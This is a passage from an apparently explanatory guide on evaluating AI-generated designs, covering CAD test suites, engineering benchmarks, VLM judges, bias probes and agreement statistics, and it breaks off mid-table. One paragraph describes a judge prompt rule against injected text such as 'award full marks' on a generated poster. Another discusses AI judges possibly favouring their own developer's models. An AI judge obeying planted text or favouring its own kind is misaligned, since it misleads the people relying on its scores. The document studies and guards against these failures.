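A written request leaves many details open, so many different shapes can satisfy it, as Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*. Say the brief specifies four legs and a seat at 45 cm, and the reference stool has a round seat and splayed legs. A generated stool with a square seat and vertical legs meets the brief, but it scores badly because much of its surface lies centimetres away from the reference. A second stool matches the reference except that every leg stops 1 mm below the seat. Its Chamfer distance is almost zero, even though the legs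 don't support the seat. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with chairs in *MUSE*.

The measure's average also leaves out requests for which a generator produced no shape, because researchers can calculate the measure only for designs that exist. A generator that fails on all the hard requests may therefore get a better average than one that gets them roughly right. Mallis and colleagues instead count a missing shape as a failed design.

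Another option is to test what the design does instead of comparing it with a reference. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark built on this principle, with 101 tasks from nine fields, including structures, robotics and control systems. One example is a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many controllers would work, so there is no single correct design to compare with. A simulation runs the proposed controller and measures, for instance, how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. Each task includes a reference design, but only to prove that the requirements can be met.

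EngDesign gives each design a score out of 100, with partial credit, and a separate pass or fail for meeting every requirement, so a reader can see when a design scores well but misses a requirement. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the tasks. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds in which it saw its own test results. These figures are now out of date, but the scoring method does not depend on the model.

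### Writing tests from the brief

CADTests, which Mallis and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the same idea to shape. They borrowed the approach from software engineering, where programmers run tests on code instead of comparing it with a model answer. Each CADTest is a short program that inspects the finished solid and returns a pass or a fail, with a message explaining why. CAD software stores the solid as a list of faces, edges and corner points, so a test can count the cylindrical faces, measure the volume or check whether a hole goes all the way through. A design passes only if it passes every test.

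The researchers began with 200 objects from an earlier benchmark. Each object has two written prompts and a reference program that builds it. The "abstract" prompt describes the shape in general terms, and the "detailed" prompt adds dimensions and proportions. One prompt, for example, describes a short, wide cylinder with a round hole through its centre.

The first step is to produce designs that are wrong in a known way. The language model GPT-4.1 edits the reference program so that the shape breaks at least one requirement, and adds a note explaining the fault. The researchers call these faulty designs mutants. One mutant of the cylinder has several small holes instead of the single central one.

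In the second step, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes tests from the prompt alone, without access to the reference program, so that the tests reflect the request rather than one particular way of meeting it. The model is also instructed to make tolerances proportional to the object's size, so that a hole can count as centred even if software rounding has moved it slightly.

In the third step, the researchers refine the tests. They run them on the reference and the mutants, as well as on copies that they have rotated, moved or slightly rescaled. The reference should pass every test, and each mutant should fail at least one. Claude receives the results, with a description of any mutant that passed every test, and then adds, rewrites or deletes tests. This repeats for up to four rounds. Finally, the researchers discard any test that the reference still fails. This left 5,937 tests, about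 15 for each prompt.

To measure how good a set of tests is, they use the mutation score:

mutation score = number of mutants that fail at least one test / total number of mutants.

After refinement the score was 0.93 for abstract prompts and 0.91 for detailed ones, but these scores are inflated because Claude had repaired the tests against the same mutants. On held-out mutants, refinement raised the score from 0.552 to 0.730 for abstract prompts and from 0.641 to 0.787 for detailed ones, so 27% and 21% of these mutants still passed every test. The tests could miss a larger share of faults in real designs, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made both the tests and the held-out mutants, and a model may be better at catching the kinds of fault it would think of itself.

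Tests can also be too strict. One prompt describes a three-step pedestal made of a big rectangle, a smaller one on top and a still smaller one on top of that, all extruded into a solid. The published tests require exactly 10 flat faces and 24 edges, which is correct if the steps are on one side. If a designer centres the rectangles, there are steps on both sides, and the pedestal has 14 faces and 36 edges. The prompt permits that shape, but it would fail the tests. Refinement could not reveal the mistake, because the only correct examples were copies of one reference. A team that writes tests for its own brief should therefore try them on several different acceptable designs. For the stool, that might mean one with a square seat and one with crossbars.

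### Whether the tests agree with people

Mallis and colleagues also compared the tests with human verdicts. Five postgraduate researchers with CAD experience opened 125 generated models in CAD software and decided whether each met the requirements in its prompt. They did not know which system had made a model or how it had done on the tests. By majority vote they accepted 98 models and rejected 27. Agreement among them was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

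The researchers then asked how well different automatic scores separate the accepted models from the rejected ones. They measured this with ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted model has a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one:

AUC = P(accepted scores better) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

AUC measures how often a score ranks an accepted model above a rejected one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that ranks every accepted model above every rejected one gets 1. This study has 98 × 27 = 2,646 pairs of an accepted and a rejected model. The share of prompt requirements that a model satisfied, according to CADTests, had an AUC of 0.848, equivalent to ordering about 2,240 pairs correctly. A VLM score based on pictures of the models had an AUC of 0.680, Chamfer distance had 0.674, and CLIP, an older model that measures how well an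 image matches a text, had 0.59.

The gap between the tests and the other three is wide enough to matter, although the exact values are uncertain because only 27 models were rejected. The AUC also gives no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable scores. The comparison somewhat favours explicit tests, because the five people were told to judge only what the prompt stated and to treat everything else as free. The result is good evidence that tests can replace people in checking stated requirements, but it is not evidence about whether the objects looked good or would feel right in the hand.

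The same tests can help a generator. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests alongside its CAD program and used the results to correct itself, 81.0% of its designs for abstract prompts passed the benchmark, compared with 71.5% when it had only the program's error messages. For detailed prompts, the figures were 62.5% and 58.0%. Giving GPT-5.2 pictures of its models from four sides made almost no difference. Abstract prompts contain fewer requirements, so their higher pass rates do not mean that the designs were better. A design for "a sturdy stool", for example, would easily pass a test of geometry alone.

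### Designs that meet every listed requirement and still don't work

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, Zhejiang University, October 2026) gives the clearest examples of what a list of requirements can miss. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CAD tasks based on real mechanical parts. Twelve tasks started from a text description, six of a shape, such as an engine block with its cylinders and water jackets, and six of a function, such as holding steel workpieces between 10 and 60 mm thick in a bench vise. The model could run code, inspect its results and revise them, and it spent between 23 minutes and more than three hours on each design.

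All 12 designs met every requirement on the researchers' lists, and 11 contained only valid solids. In the other, a six-legged robot chassis, three of the 907 solids had surfaces that passed through themselves. This is impressive for tasks as hard as designing an engine block.

Closer inspection showed that some designs had faults even though they met all their requirements. An impeller, a wheel with curved blades that moves a fluid, met all ten, but the upper part of each main blade stopped short of the hub. A robotic gripper that a motor should open and close through gears met all 12. However, the small gear on the motor shaft had 0.1 mm of clearance all round and no screw or other fastening, so the shaft could not reliably turn it. In an extra run without web search, the robot chassis again met its 12 requirements, but its protective tubing ran down to feet that contained no wires, so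 the tubes had nothing to protect and their ends hung loose.

The lists could not catch these faults because no requirement covered them. Nobody had written that the gear must turn with the shaft, presumably because it seemed too obvious. In a harder test in the same study, a similar fault did violate a listed requirement. GPT-6 Astra designed a small electric helicopter in which the rods that set the angle of the rotor blades ended about 3 mm short of the part that moves them. The requirements included flight control, so the design failed on that point, and it met only nine of the 12 requirements.

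A team can turn each such discovery into a new test. Once someone has noticed a loose gear, a program can check every later design for a fastening between gear and shaft. For the stool, a test would check that every leg touches the seat and that every part carries load or joins two others. A test for useless parts needs some care, because a part with no mechanical purpose may be there for its looks.

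### Whether the designer can change the model

A designer who thinks the generated stool looks too heavy will want to make the legs thinner and look again. This works only if the rest of the model adjusts to match. For instance, the sockets in the seat have to shrink with the legs.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 11 other CAD models. They gave GPT-6 Astra the finished shape of each, with no construction history, and asked it to rebuild the shape as an editable model in SOLIDWORKS, a widely used CAD program. It produced an editable file in all 11 cases, but only six of the rebuilt models were valid solids. The researchers tested edits only on those six, changing ten dimensions on each, one at a time. To pass, an edit had to take effect, update the features that depended on the changed dimension, leave a valid solid and be reversible.

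Of the 60 edits, 52 (87%) passed, but only six of the original 11 models reached the editing stage. Four of the 11 passed both the validity check and all ten edits. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed up its holes, because the holes did not follow the surface outwards. This fault was not visible in the first version, so the only way to find such faults is to change some dimensions and rebuild the model.

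The counts apply to GPT-6 Astra as of October 2026, and later models may do better. The test is easy to repeat. A team can pick the five dimensions it most expects to change, have a script increase and decrease each one by 10%, and run the validity check after every change.

### Parts that have to fit together

Many products consist of several parts, and the joints between them matter for whether the product feels solid. Dong and colleagues built MUSE to test this. It has 106 designs, many of them furniture, and each comes with a specification that lists the parts, which parts connect, the type of each joint and the permitted clearance. An AI model writes a program that builds the assembly, and the assembly then goes through five checks:

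- The program runs and produces a shape.
- Every part is a valid solid, and no two parts occupy the same space.
- The expected parts are present.
- The right parts are connected, by the right type of joint and with a suitable clearance.
- The design appears able to do its job and to stay stable in use.

Software carries out the first four. For a rectangular peg in a rectangular socket, it finds the four pairs of facing walls and calculates the clearance in each direction as

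Δ = width of socket − width of peg.

Clearance directly affects sturdiness. If a leg of the 45 cm stool fits into a socket 25 mm deep with 0.3 mm of clearance and no glue, the leg can tilt by about 0.3/25, or 0.012 radians, which moves the foot by about 5 mm. Most people would notice that as a wobble, but the tipping formula doesn't account for it.

The table shows how four of the models did. Joint types are scored from 0 to 100, with penalties for both missing and extra joints. The other figures are percentages of the 106 designs.

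| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Correct joint types | Passes all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1 | 89.6 | 74.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 33.0 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1 | 56.6 | 41.2 | 22.6 |

GPT-6 Astra produced a shape for 105 of the 106 designs, but only 61 passed all five checks. A joint can also be the right type but fit badly. GPT-5.5 had the second-best score for joint types but the largest average error in clearance, at 0.475 mm. An extra half-millimetre of clearance in the stool's 25 mm socket would let the foot move about 9 mm more. MiniMax-M2.7 had the smallest average error, at 0.2 mm, but passed all five checks on fewer than 5% of the designs. The average includes only joints that the software could find and measure, and Dong and colleagues suspect that MiniMax-M2.7 made simpler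 ones.

A VLM does the fifth check from engineering drawings of the assembly. Its verdicts correlated fairly well with those of four human raters on 20 designs (between 0.77 and 0.84 for three VLMs), but both the VLM and the raters judged from rendered views, and nobody put a load on a real chair. Dong and colleagues also say that they have not manufactured the reference designs, so even a perfect score does not prove that someone could build the object and sit on it.

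MUSE suits projects in which the team has already decided how the product divides into parts. A chair's specification might require one seat panel, four legs and a backrest, which would make a design with crossbars wrong. At the start of the stool project, such a specification would rule out most of the ideas the owner might like, including some that solve the conflict between thin legs and stiffness.

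### Strength after a change of style

Changing a design to improve its look can make a sound part too weak to use. In *MechStyle*, a study led from MIT, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 30 popular objects from Thingiverse, a website where people share designs for 3D printing, and first checked that each was strong enough. An AI system then restyled every object in six ways, following prompts such as "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". The system shifts thousands of points on the surface a little at a time, so the texture becomes part of the object's shape.

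The researchers simulated dropping each of the 180 results from 1.5 metres onto a hard floor. They used finite element analysis, which divides a solid into small blocks and calculates the stress in each. If the stress anywhere exceeded 45.6 MPa, the point at which the printing plastic PLA deforms permanently, they counted the object as likely to break. Only 25.55% of the restyled objects stayed within this limit.

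The outcome depended on the combination of object and style. A pen holder in the "brick" style developed stresses four times the limit, but the same pen holder in "green" survived because that prompt changed little except the colour. A phone stand in "brick" also survived because its walls were thicker. A general rule such as "avoid brick textures" would reject sound designs and accept weak ones, so each restyled object needs its own simulation.

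MechStyle, the system that the researchers built in response, runs the simulation during restyling and holds back changes where the stress is high. In the simplest version, a point that would have moved by a distance d moves by

d′ = d × (1 − s/σ),

where s is the stress at that point and σ is a critical stress. A region with no stress takes on the full texture, and one at the critical stress stays as it is. Depending on the settings, between 80.2% and 100% of the objects then survived the simulated drop. Simulation is slow, however. One restyling step took 2.67 seconds on average and one simulation 4.61 minutes, so simulating after each of the 200 steps would take over 15 hours per object. The better settings run a simulation only when a thin or highly stressed area has changed noticeably.

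The system used the same simulated drop to guide the restyling and to grade the result, so the 100% figure is better evidence that the method achieves its aim than that the objects would last in real use. Faruqi and colleagues acknowledge that a drop test does not represent the loads of a particular use and that the simulation leaves out details of the printing process. For a stool, the relevant load is a heavy person rocking it on two of its legs, and the team would have to specify that load itself.

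The evidence on appearance is weaker. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of style, but they measured style with CLIP, which did little better than chance in the study by Mallis and colleagues. That study used a different task, so CLIP may be more reliable here. However, the researchers did not ask people whether the stronger pen holder looked as much like brick as the weaker one.

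### When the criteria already exist

Automatic checking has gone furthest where engineers had agreed on the criteria long before AI. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to design the floating foundation for a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. Published rules cover such structures in detail. The load on each steel member, divided by the load it is allowed to carry, must not exceed 1.0. Fatigue damage must stay within limits over a 25-year life with a safety factor of 3, and the structure's natural frequency must stay clear of the frequencies produced by the turning blades.

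In this system, a language model decides which engineering program to run next and what to do when a result breaks a rule, while the programs do the calculations. Topology optimisation first finds a layout for the steel, a second program adjusts the dimensions, and a third simulates wind and waves. A scoring module then rates the design from 0 to 100 on each of capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The search ends when the weighted total reaches 85 and all five ratings are at least 60. Like the stool rubric, this combines a weighted total with minimum requirements, so low steel costs cannot make up for a foundation that would crack.

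The best candidate scored 91. The researchers submitted it to the China Classification Society, which sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, about stability, strength and fatigue, and the moorings. They granted approval in principle after some refinements to the design. By the researchers' figures, the foundation needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than that of TuQiang, a turbine of the same size that more than 200 people developed over two years.

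One approval cannot establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that their threshold of 85 faithfully predicts what a classification society will accept. They submitted no design that scored 70 or 80, which the society might also have approved, and the design they did submit changed during the review. The approval is still significant because it came from outside experts who had no part in the scoring. It covers only the concept, and people still have to do the detailed design and plan the fabrication.

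The researchers say that using their approach elsewhere requires software that can simulate the design reliably, performance criteria that already exist as numerical limits, and a set of existing designs for comparison. The stool could meet all three requirements for tipping and strength. "Looks light" does not meet the second requirement because there is no agreed limit on how heavy a stool may look, and any number the team chose would be the team's own proxy for looking light.

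## Setting up an AI model as a judge of designs

Calculations don't score "looks light" and score only part of "feels sturdy", so a team with hundreds of generated stools may want an AI judge to score the rest. The quickest kind to set up is a prompted judge, a general-purpose VLM that takes pictures of a stool, the brief and a rubric and returns a score. It needs no extra training, but its scores depend on the pictures, the wording of the prompt and how the team combines its answers.

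### What the judge sees

A judge can receive a sketch, rendered views of a CAD model, a written description, measurements or a mixture of these. In *EXPCONCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a system writes CAD programs from short descriptions such as "a flat plate with two circular through holes", and GPT-5 scores from 0 to 10 how well the resulting shape matches the description. Such judges usually get three flat views, from the front, top and right. The researchers compared these with two diagonal views taken from opposite corners of the object.

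The three flat views show only three of a box's six faces, so a recess in the underside stays hidden. The two diagonal views show three faces each, and together they show all six.

To test the change, five people with CAD experience scored 50 shapes against their descriptions on a ten-point scale. They could rotate each model freely on a screen. The researchers then compared the average human ranking with the judge's ranking, using Spearman's correlation:

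ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of shapes and d is the difference between a shape's positions in the two rankings. The judge reached 0.84 with two diagonal views and 0.71 with three flat ones. With only 50 shapes, the plausible ranges are wide, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.8, but both sets of scores cover the same shapes, so the difference may be more reliable than the overlap suggests.

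The people and the model were checking whether the shape matched the words, and the pictures suited that task. The software scaled every object to the same size, and the judge was prompted to ignore colour, material and lighting. A café team that copied this setup would lose information it needs. A 65 cm stool and a doll's stool would appear the same size, and the judge would have to ignore a dark finish that makes a stool look heavy. For "looks light", the team should show the real finish, include a person or a table for scale, and add the view from the café door. The diagonal view from below is still useful for checking crossbars, even though no customer sees the stool from there.

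The prompt needs proofreading when the pictures change, to make sure the text still matches them. In their published prompt, Liu and colleagues introduce two diagonal views, then ask for findings from "the three views" and give a sample answer that mentions a top view.

Text and pictures can each supply what the other leaves out, so a judge that sees only one of them may miss part of the design. *Uncovering the limits of visual-language models in engineering knowledge representation* (Consoloni, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shaft in a bearing. A caption may explain that the shaft rotates and withstands radial forces while the drawing shows its taper, or the caption may give the taper while arrows in the drawing show the rotation and the forces.

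Adding pictures does not always bring a model closer to people, however. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) used design sketches with descriptions and questions of the form "is A closer to B than C?" From people's answers, the researchers built an ordinal embedding, a map that places each design as a point so that, as far as possible,

distance(A, B) < distance(A, C) whenever people found A closer to B.

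The map is called ordinal because it uses only the order of the distances. Language models also produce a kind of map, representing each description as a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for similar meanings. The researchers checked how often the distances between embeddings gave the same answers as people. Text alone seemed to miss some of the nuances that people noticed, but text-based embeddings matched more of the individual answers than embeddings that combined text and images.

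The method is an easy way for a team to find out which features a judge uses to compare designs. If the owner groups stools by the shape of their legs and the judge groups them by colour, the judge is probably not ready to score lightness. Similarity doesn't measure quality, though, since two similar stools can both be ugly.

Measurements are best given as numbers. If the CAD software has calculated that the seat sways 3 mm under a push, the team can put that figure in the prompt instead of asking the judge to estimate it from a picture. The team should also score "looks light" in a separate run without the figures, because a judge that reads "2.8 kg" may report that the stool looks light regardless of how it looks.

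### Rubric, reasons and examples

*DesignTaste* shows a judge's full rubric. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, receives one image at a time with the brief and gives a whole number from 0 to 10 on each of five dimensions. The total out of 100 is the weighted average multiplied by ten. Originality has the largest weight, at 3 out of 10. The prompt describes the points on the scale, with 5–6 for adequate or mixed work and 9–10 for work that is exceptional and rare. It also tells the judge not to favour photorealism or polish, and to treat any writing in the image as material to evaluate and never as an instruction, since words such as "award full marks" on a generated poster might otherwise raise its score.

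A team should ask the model for reasons as well as scores. The order matters in principle, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. An explanation that comes after the score cannot have influenced the score, unless the model worked through the problem before answering. Liu and colleagues ask for the reasoning first and *DesignTaste* puts the scores first, but neither compares the two orders.

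Rated examples also help to define the scale. Edwards and colleagues gave them to most of their sketch judges. For the stool, the examples should cover the whole range from heavy to light, and none should be a near copy of a candidate, since the judge might repeat the example's rating.

### Award-winning and generated work under one rubric

The *DesignTaste* researchers used their judge to compare professional designs with generated ones. They took 100 winning posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 303 winning works from the ADC awards, which cover 20 categories such as packaging, books and product design. An AI model drafted a brief for each work that left the appearance open, and six image generators responded to it. The judge scored winners and generated images separately, without knowing which was which. These are its average scores for the posters:

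| Dimension | Weight | Award-winning posters | ArtArk | Other five generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic expression | 2 | 8.04 | 8.27 | 7.79–8.09 |
| Creative originality | 3 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 6.15–6.54 |
| Visual organisation | 1.5 | 7.01 | 8.29 | 7.59–8.21 |
| Aesthetic expression | 2 | 8.23 | 8.32 | 7.85–8.08 |
| Formal completion | 1.5 | 8.04 | 8.40 | 7.49–8.16 |
| Total out of 100 | | 78.3 | 79.6 | 72.4–75.8 |

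One generator, ArtArk, scored higher overall than the prizewinners, but its lead depends on how the criteria are weighted. Its advantage in visual organisation adds 1.9 points to the total, and its deficit in originality takes away 1.7. If originality counted for more than about 43% of the total instead of 30%, the prizewinners would be ahead. On the ADC works, ArtArk led by 0.4 points, and an originality weight of 36% would reverse the order.

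The most surprising score is the 7.01 for visual organisation, a dimension on which all six generators beat the prizewinning posters. The generated posters may be better organised. Or the prizewinners may have broken the usual rules of layout on purpose, and the judge marked them down for it despite being prompted to respect intentional roughness. Ratings from designers could show which explanation is right, but the researchers did not collect any.

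There are other reasons for caution. Each prizewinner was represented by the first image on its award page, which might show only a detail or a still from a film, whereas the generators made their images to answer the brief. The code and data are on GitHub under the name ArtArk-AI, which suggests a connection with the top-scoring generator. Nearly all of the evidence concerns graphic and visual design. Only 14 of the 403 tasks were product design, and the judge saw only a single picture for those too.

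### Scoring one design or comparing two

Individual designs often get the same score. One *DesignTaste* brief asked for a poster for a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal, and four of the six generators scored 74.0. On a brief for an art festival, four scored 77.0. The judge gives whole-number scores that mostly average between 7 and 8, so it has few ways to separate good designs from slightly better ones.

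Asking an AI judge which of two designs is better forces it to distinguish between them. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs this way on 250 pairs drawn from posters and photography, brand designs, books and technical material. Three human experts had chosen the better item in each pair, and the models agreed with the experts' majority on 95–97% of pairs. Most of the pairs were easy, however. The experts were unanimous on 247 of them, and all five models scored 100% on the brand, book and technical pairs. On the poster and photography pairs, they scored 84–91%. Wu and colleagues advise treating a category in which every model gets full marks as unmeasured rather than solved. A café team would likewise learn little by asking its judge to choose between a good stool and a very bad one.

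The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each design a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose a judge compares three stools, ten times per pair. Stool A beats B 7 times and C 9 times, and B beats C 6 times. That makes 16 wins for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C can have a strength of 1. The program then looks for the strengths at which each stool's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which are about 5.6 for A and 1.9 for B. For A, the check is

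10 × 5.6/(5.6 + 1.9) + 10 × 5.6/(5.6 + 1) ≈ 7.5 + 8.5 = 16.

The model estimates that A would beat B 75% of the time, slightly more than the 70% in the data, because it also uses their results against C.

When every stool is compared with every other equally often, counting wins gives the same order as the Bradley–Terry model. The model becomes useful when there are too many designs to compare every pair. Twenty stools make 190 pairs, or 380 questions if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Bradley–Terry can work with a fraction of the pairs because a win against a strong stool counts for more than a win against a weak one. Wu and colleagues use it only when each item has been compared with at least three others on average, which for twenty stools means at least 30 pairs. The comparisons also have to connect all the designs, because if ten stools are never compared with the other ten,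 the two groups can't be ranked against each other.

A stool that wins every comparison has no finite strength, so programs usually add a small number of artificial wins and losses. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three get the same strength, and the ranking doesn't show that the judge seems to use a different standard for each pair. Strengths are only relative, so the best of twenty heavy-looking stools still comes first. Including the café's present stool and one that the owner admires gives the team two fixed points for comparison. Stools that fail a must-have criterion should not be included in the comparisons.

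### Combining repeated runs

A judge may give the same stool a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but leaves any consistent error untouched. If σ is the spread between runs, b the consistent error and n the number of independent runs, then

average squared error = b² + σ²/n.

With a spread of 1 point and a consistent error of 0.5, the typical error is about 1.1 points for one run and 0.6 for the average of nine, and averaging more runs cannot reduce it below 0.5.

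Liu and colleagues set their judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. This makes repeated answers nearly identical, but it can hide the fact that a slightly different prompt might have produced a different score. Varying a detail that should not affect the score, such as the order of the pictures or of the rated examples, is more informative because the spread across runs shows how much the score depends on that detail.

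For comparisons, the team can run each pair in both orders and take a majority vote over the repeats. If the winner changes with the order, each stool gets half a win. The individual answers are also worth keeping, because a stool on which the runs disagree is a good one to show to a person.

### Prompted judges and judges trained on ratings

A team can train a model on human ratings instead of prompting a general one. *DesignTaste* describes two well-known examples for generated images. ImageReward was trained on people's ratings and rankings, and PickScore on the choices people made between pairs of images while using a generator. Each gives a single score for overall preference, which does not show whether people liked the idea, the layout or the colours.

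In *A Creative Agent is Worth a 64-Token Template*, Shi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge on images of furniture and buildings made from prompts such as "a creative vinyl record-inspired skyscraper". Trained models, including ImageReward and PickScore, assessed appeal and fit to the prompt, while GPT-4o and a group of users assessed originality and how well the two ideas had merged. This division is sensible because people can like a picture of an ordinary tower. To filter the system's training images, the researchers used an AI evaluator for the narrower task of detecting failed fusions, in which the two ideas merely stood side by side, the main object had disappeared or the style was missing. A model can probably detect these failures more reliably than it can judge creativity.

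A prompted judge can start with no ratings or a handful of examples, but a trained judge needs far more data. According to Consoloni and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained a model to assess creativity on 1,086 sketches with handwritten descriptions, and Su and colleagues trained one to judge vehicle designs on 2,571 items of online text and images. Consoloni and colleagues consider even these datasets small. If three experts each spent a minute on every one of 1,086 sketches, the ratings would take about 54 hours of their time in total. Testing either kind of judge also requires separate ratings that were not used to prompt or train it.

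Training a model on a large amount of engineering material does not replace giving it human ratings. Consoloni and colleagues trained CLIP further on 1.1 million patents, each represented by its main drawing and first claim, then tested whether it could find the older patents that examiners had cited for an invention. Its best score for the top five results rose from 0.081 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test measures search rather than judgment, and CLIP read only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each claim, so a recent VLM might do much better. But the training taught CLIP which drawing belongs to which text, while a model that scores sturdiness needs examples of things that people found sturdy or flimsy.

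The café team has only a dozen existing stools and a short deadline, so a prompted judge is the obvious choice. The team can also change how the judge interprets "light" by editing the prompt, whereas a trained judge would need new ratings. A furniture company with thousands of customer ratings for one type of chair might get a cheaper and more consistent judge by training one.

### Probes for known faults

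A probe is a small experiment on the judge. The team either changes one thing that should not affect the score or breaks one thing that should, then checks whether the score changes.

| Suspected fault | Probe | Result from a sound judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to order | Show the same two stools in the opposite order | Same choice |
| Sensitivity to length | Pad the description with sentences that add no facts | Same score |
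| Sensitivity to rendering quality | Add blur or noise to the picture of an unchanged stool | Same score |
| Appearance over function | Remove a leg from the model and keep the view and lighting | Much lower score for sturdiness |
| Preference for its own kind | Have judges from two companies score designs from both companies' generators | Same gap between the generators |

Each probe needs a baseline that shows how much the judge's scores vary when nothing has changed. If scores for the same stool differ by half a point from run to run, a change of 0.3 after padding the description could be ordinary variation. Averaging the results from twenty or thirty stools, some good and some bad, is more reliable than testing one.

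The order of items can mislead the people who build a test as well as the judge. In Wu and colleagues' original pairs, the better item came first 95.6% of the time, so a rule that always picked the first item would have scored 95.6% without looking at either. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 95.6%, but on a version with shuffled positions, where the same rule would have scored only about 47%. File names caused a similar problem, since a rule that looked for a telltale word in each one scored 91.2%. A team should therefore shuffle the positions and give its image files random names before testing.

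The evidence on length comes from the dialogue research mentioned earlier, which studied text rather than designs. But designs often come with a description, so a generator that writes three paragraphs about its stool might have an advantage over one that writes a sentence. The simplest remedy is to rewrite all descriptions to the same template and length before the judge sees them.

A well-rendered image can also show a design that would not work. In *Enhancing Plausibility Evaluation for Generated Designs with Denoising Autoencoder*, Fan, Trigui and colleagues discuss Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure for image generators. FID uses a neural network to extract features from a set of generated images and a set of real ones, then compares the statistics of the two sets of features. Human designers care more about whether a design is structurally plausible, with no component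 missing, than about blur or noise, but FID tends to penalize blur and noise more than errors in what the picture shows.

A related thesis chapter, *Evaluating the Plausibility with Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a test that any team can copy. One set of design images has patches masked out or swapped, so the object no longer makes sense. The other set shows intact objects with blur or noise added. The damaged objects scored better on FID and two similar measures, but human designers preferred the intact ones.

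A prompted VLM works differently from these measures, and if it can reason about a picture, it may detect a missing leg that FID would miss. The team can test this by having its judge choose between a blurred picture of an intact stool and a sharp picture of one with three legs and an empty socket. It can then try smaller faults, first a leg shortened by 5 cm and then one shortened by 1 cm, to find the size at which the judge stops detecting them. The geometric checks have to cover faults below that size.

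A preference for the judge's own kind is the hardest fault to isolate, because nobody can change which model made a design and leave the design the same. Comparing two judges gives a partial answer:

excess = (judge 1's average for generator 1 − its average for generator 2) − (judge 2's average for generator 1 − its average for generator 2).

Suppose judge 1 gives generators 1 and 2 average scores of 7.5 and 6.5, and judge 2 gives them 7.0 and 6.8. Judge 1 puts generator 1 ahead by 1.0 point and judge 2 puts it ahead by 0.2, so the excess is 0.8 points in favour of generator 1. Either judge 1 favours generator 1 or judge 2 favours generator 2, and only ratings from people can show which judge is biased.

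Either of the design judges above could have favoured work from its own developer's models. GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.60 to CAD models it had helped to make and 6.26 to those made with Qwen3.5-27B. The CAD models made with GPT-5 were also closer to the reference shapes, so favouritism cannot be the whole explanation. In *DesignTaste*, an OpenAI model judged three OpenAI image generators, which came second, third and fourth on the ADC tasks, ahead of Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream. The OpenAI generators may have deserved those places, but the study has no second judge for comparison.

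## Measuring whether the judge agrees with expert designers

Before a team uses an AI judge to score hundreds of stools, it should compare the judge's ratings of some of them with expert designers' ratings. A judge can do well on one agreement statistic and badly on another. Experts also disagree with each other, so the team needs to know how closely two experts agree before it decides how closely the judge should agree with them.

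### What each statistic measures

Suppose an expert and an AI judge each look at 100 stool designs and accept 10 of them, but only two designs are on both lists.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 2 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 82 |

Exact agreement is the share of designs on which they give the same verdict, here 84%. That sounds high, but nearly all of it comes from designs that both rejected. If the judge had picked its ten at random, both would have accepted about 1% of the designs (0.1 × 0.1) and rejected about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds this chance level:

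κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

Kappa can be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, even if the raters differ on only a few designs. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, reports alternatives such as PABAK, which equals 2pₒ − 1. For the stools, PABAK is 0.68. But a judge that rejected all 100 stools would find none of the good designs and still agree with the expert 90% of the time, which gives a PABAK of 0.80. Its kappa would be 0. Kappa is therefore a better guide than PABAK for a team that wants to find a few good designs among many, and the table of counts is better than either.

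On a rating scale, a 5 instead of a 6 is a smaller miss than a 1 instead of a 6. Quadratically weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) / (average squared difference if the ratings were paired at random).

A small example makes the other statistics easier to compare. An expert rates five stools 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for lightness. A strict judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a backwards judge rates them 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

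| Question | Statistic | Strict judge | Backwards judge |
|---|---|---|---|
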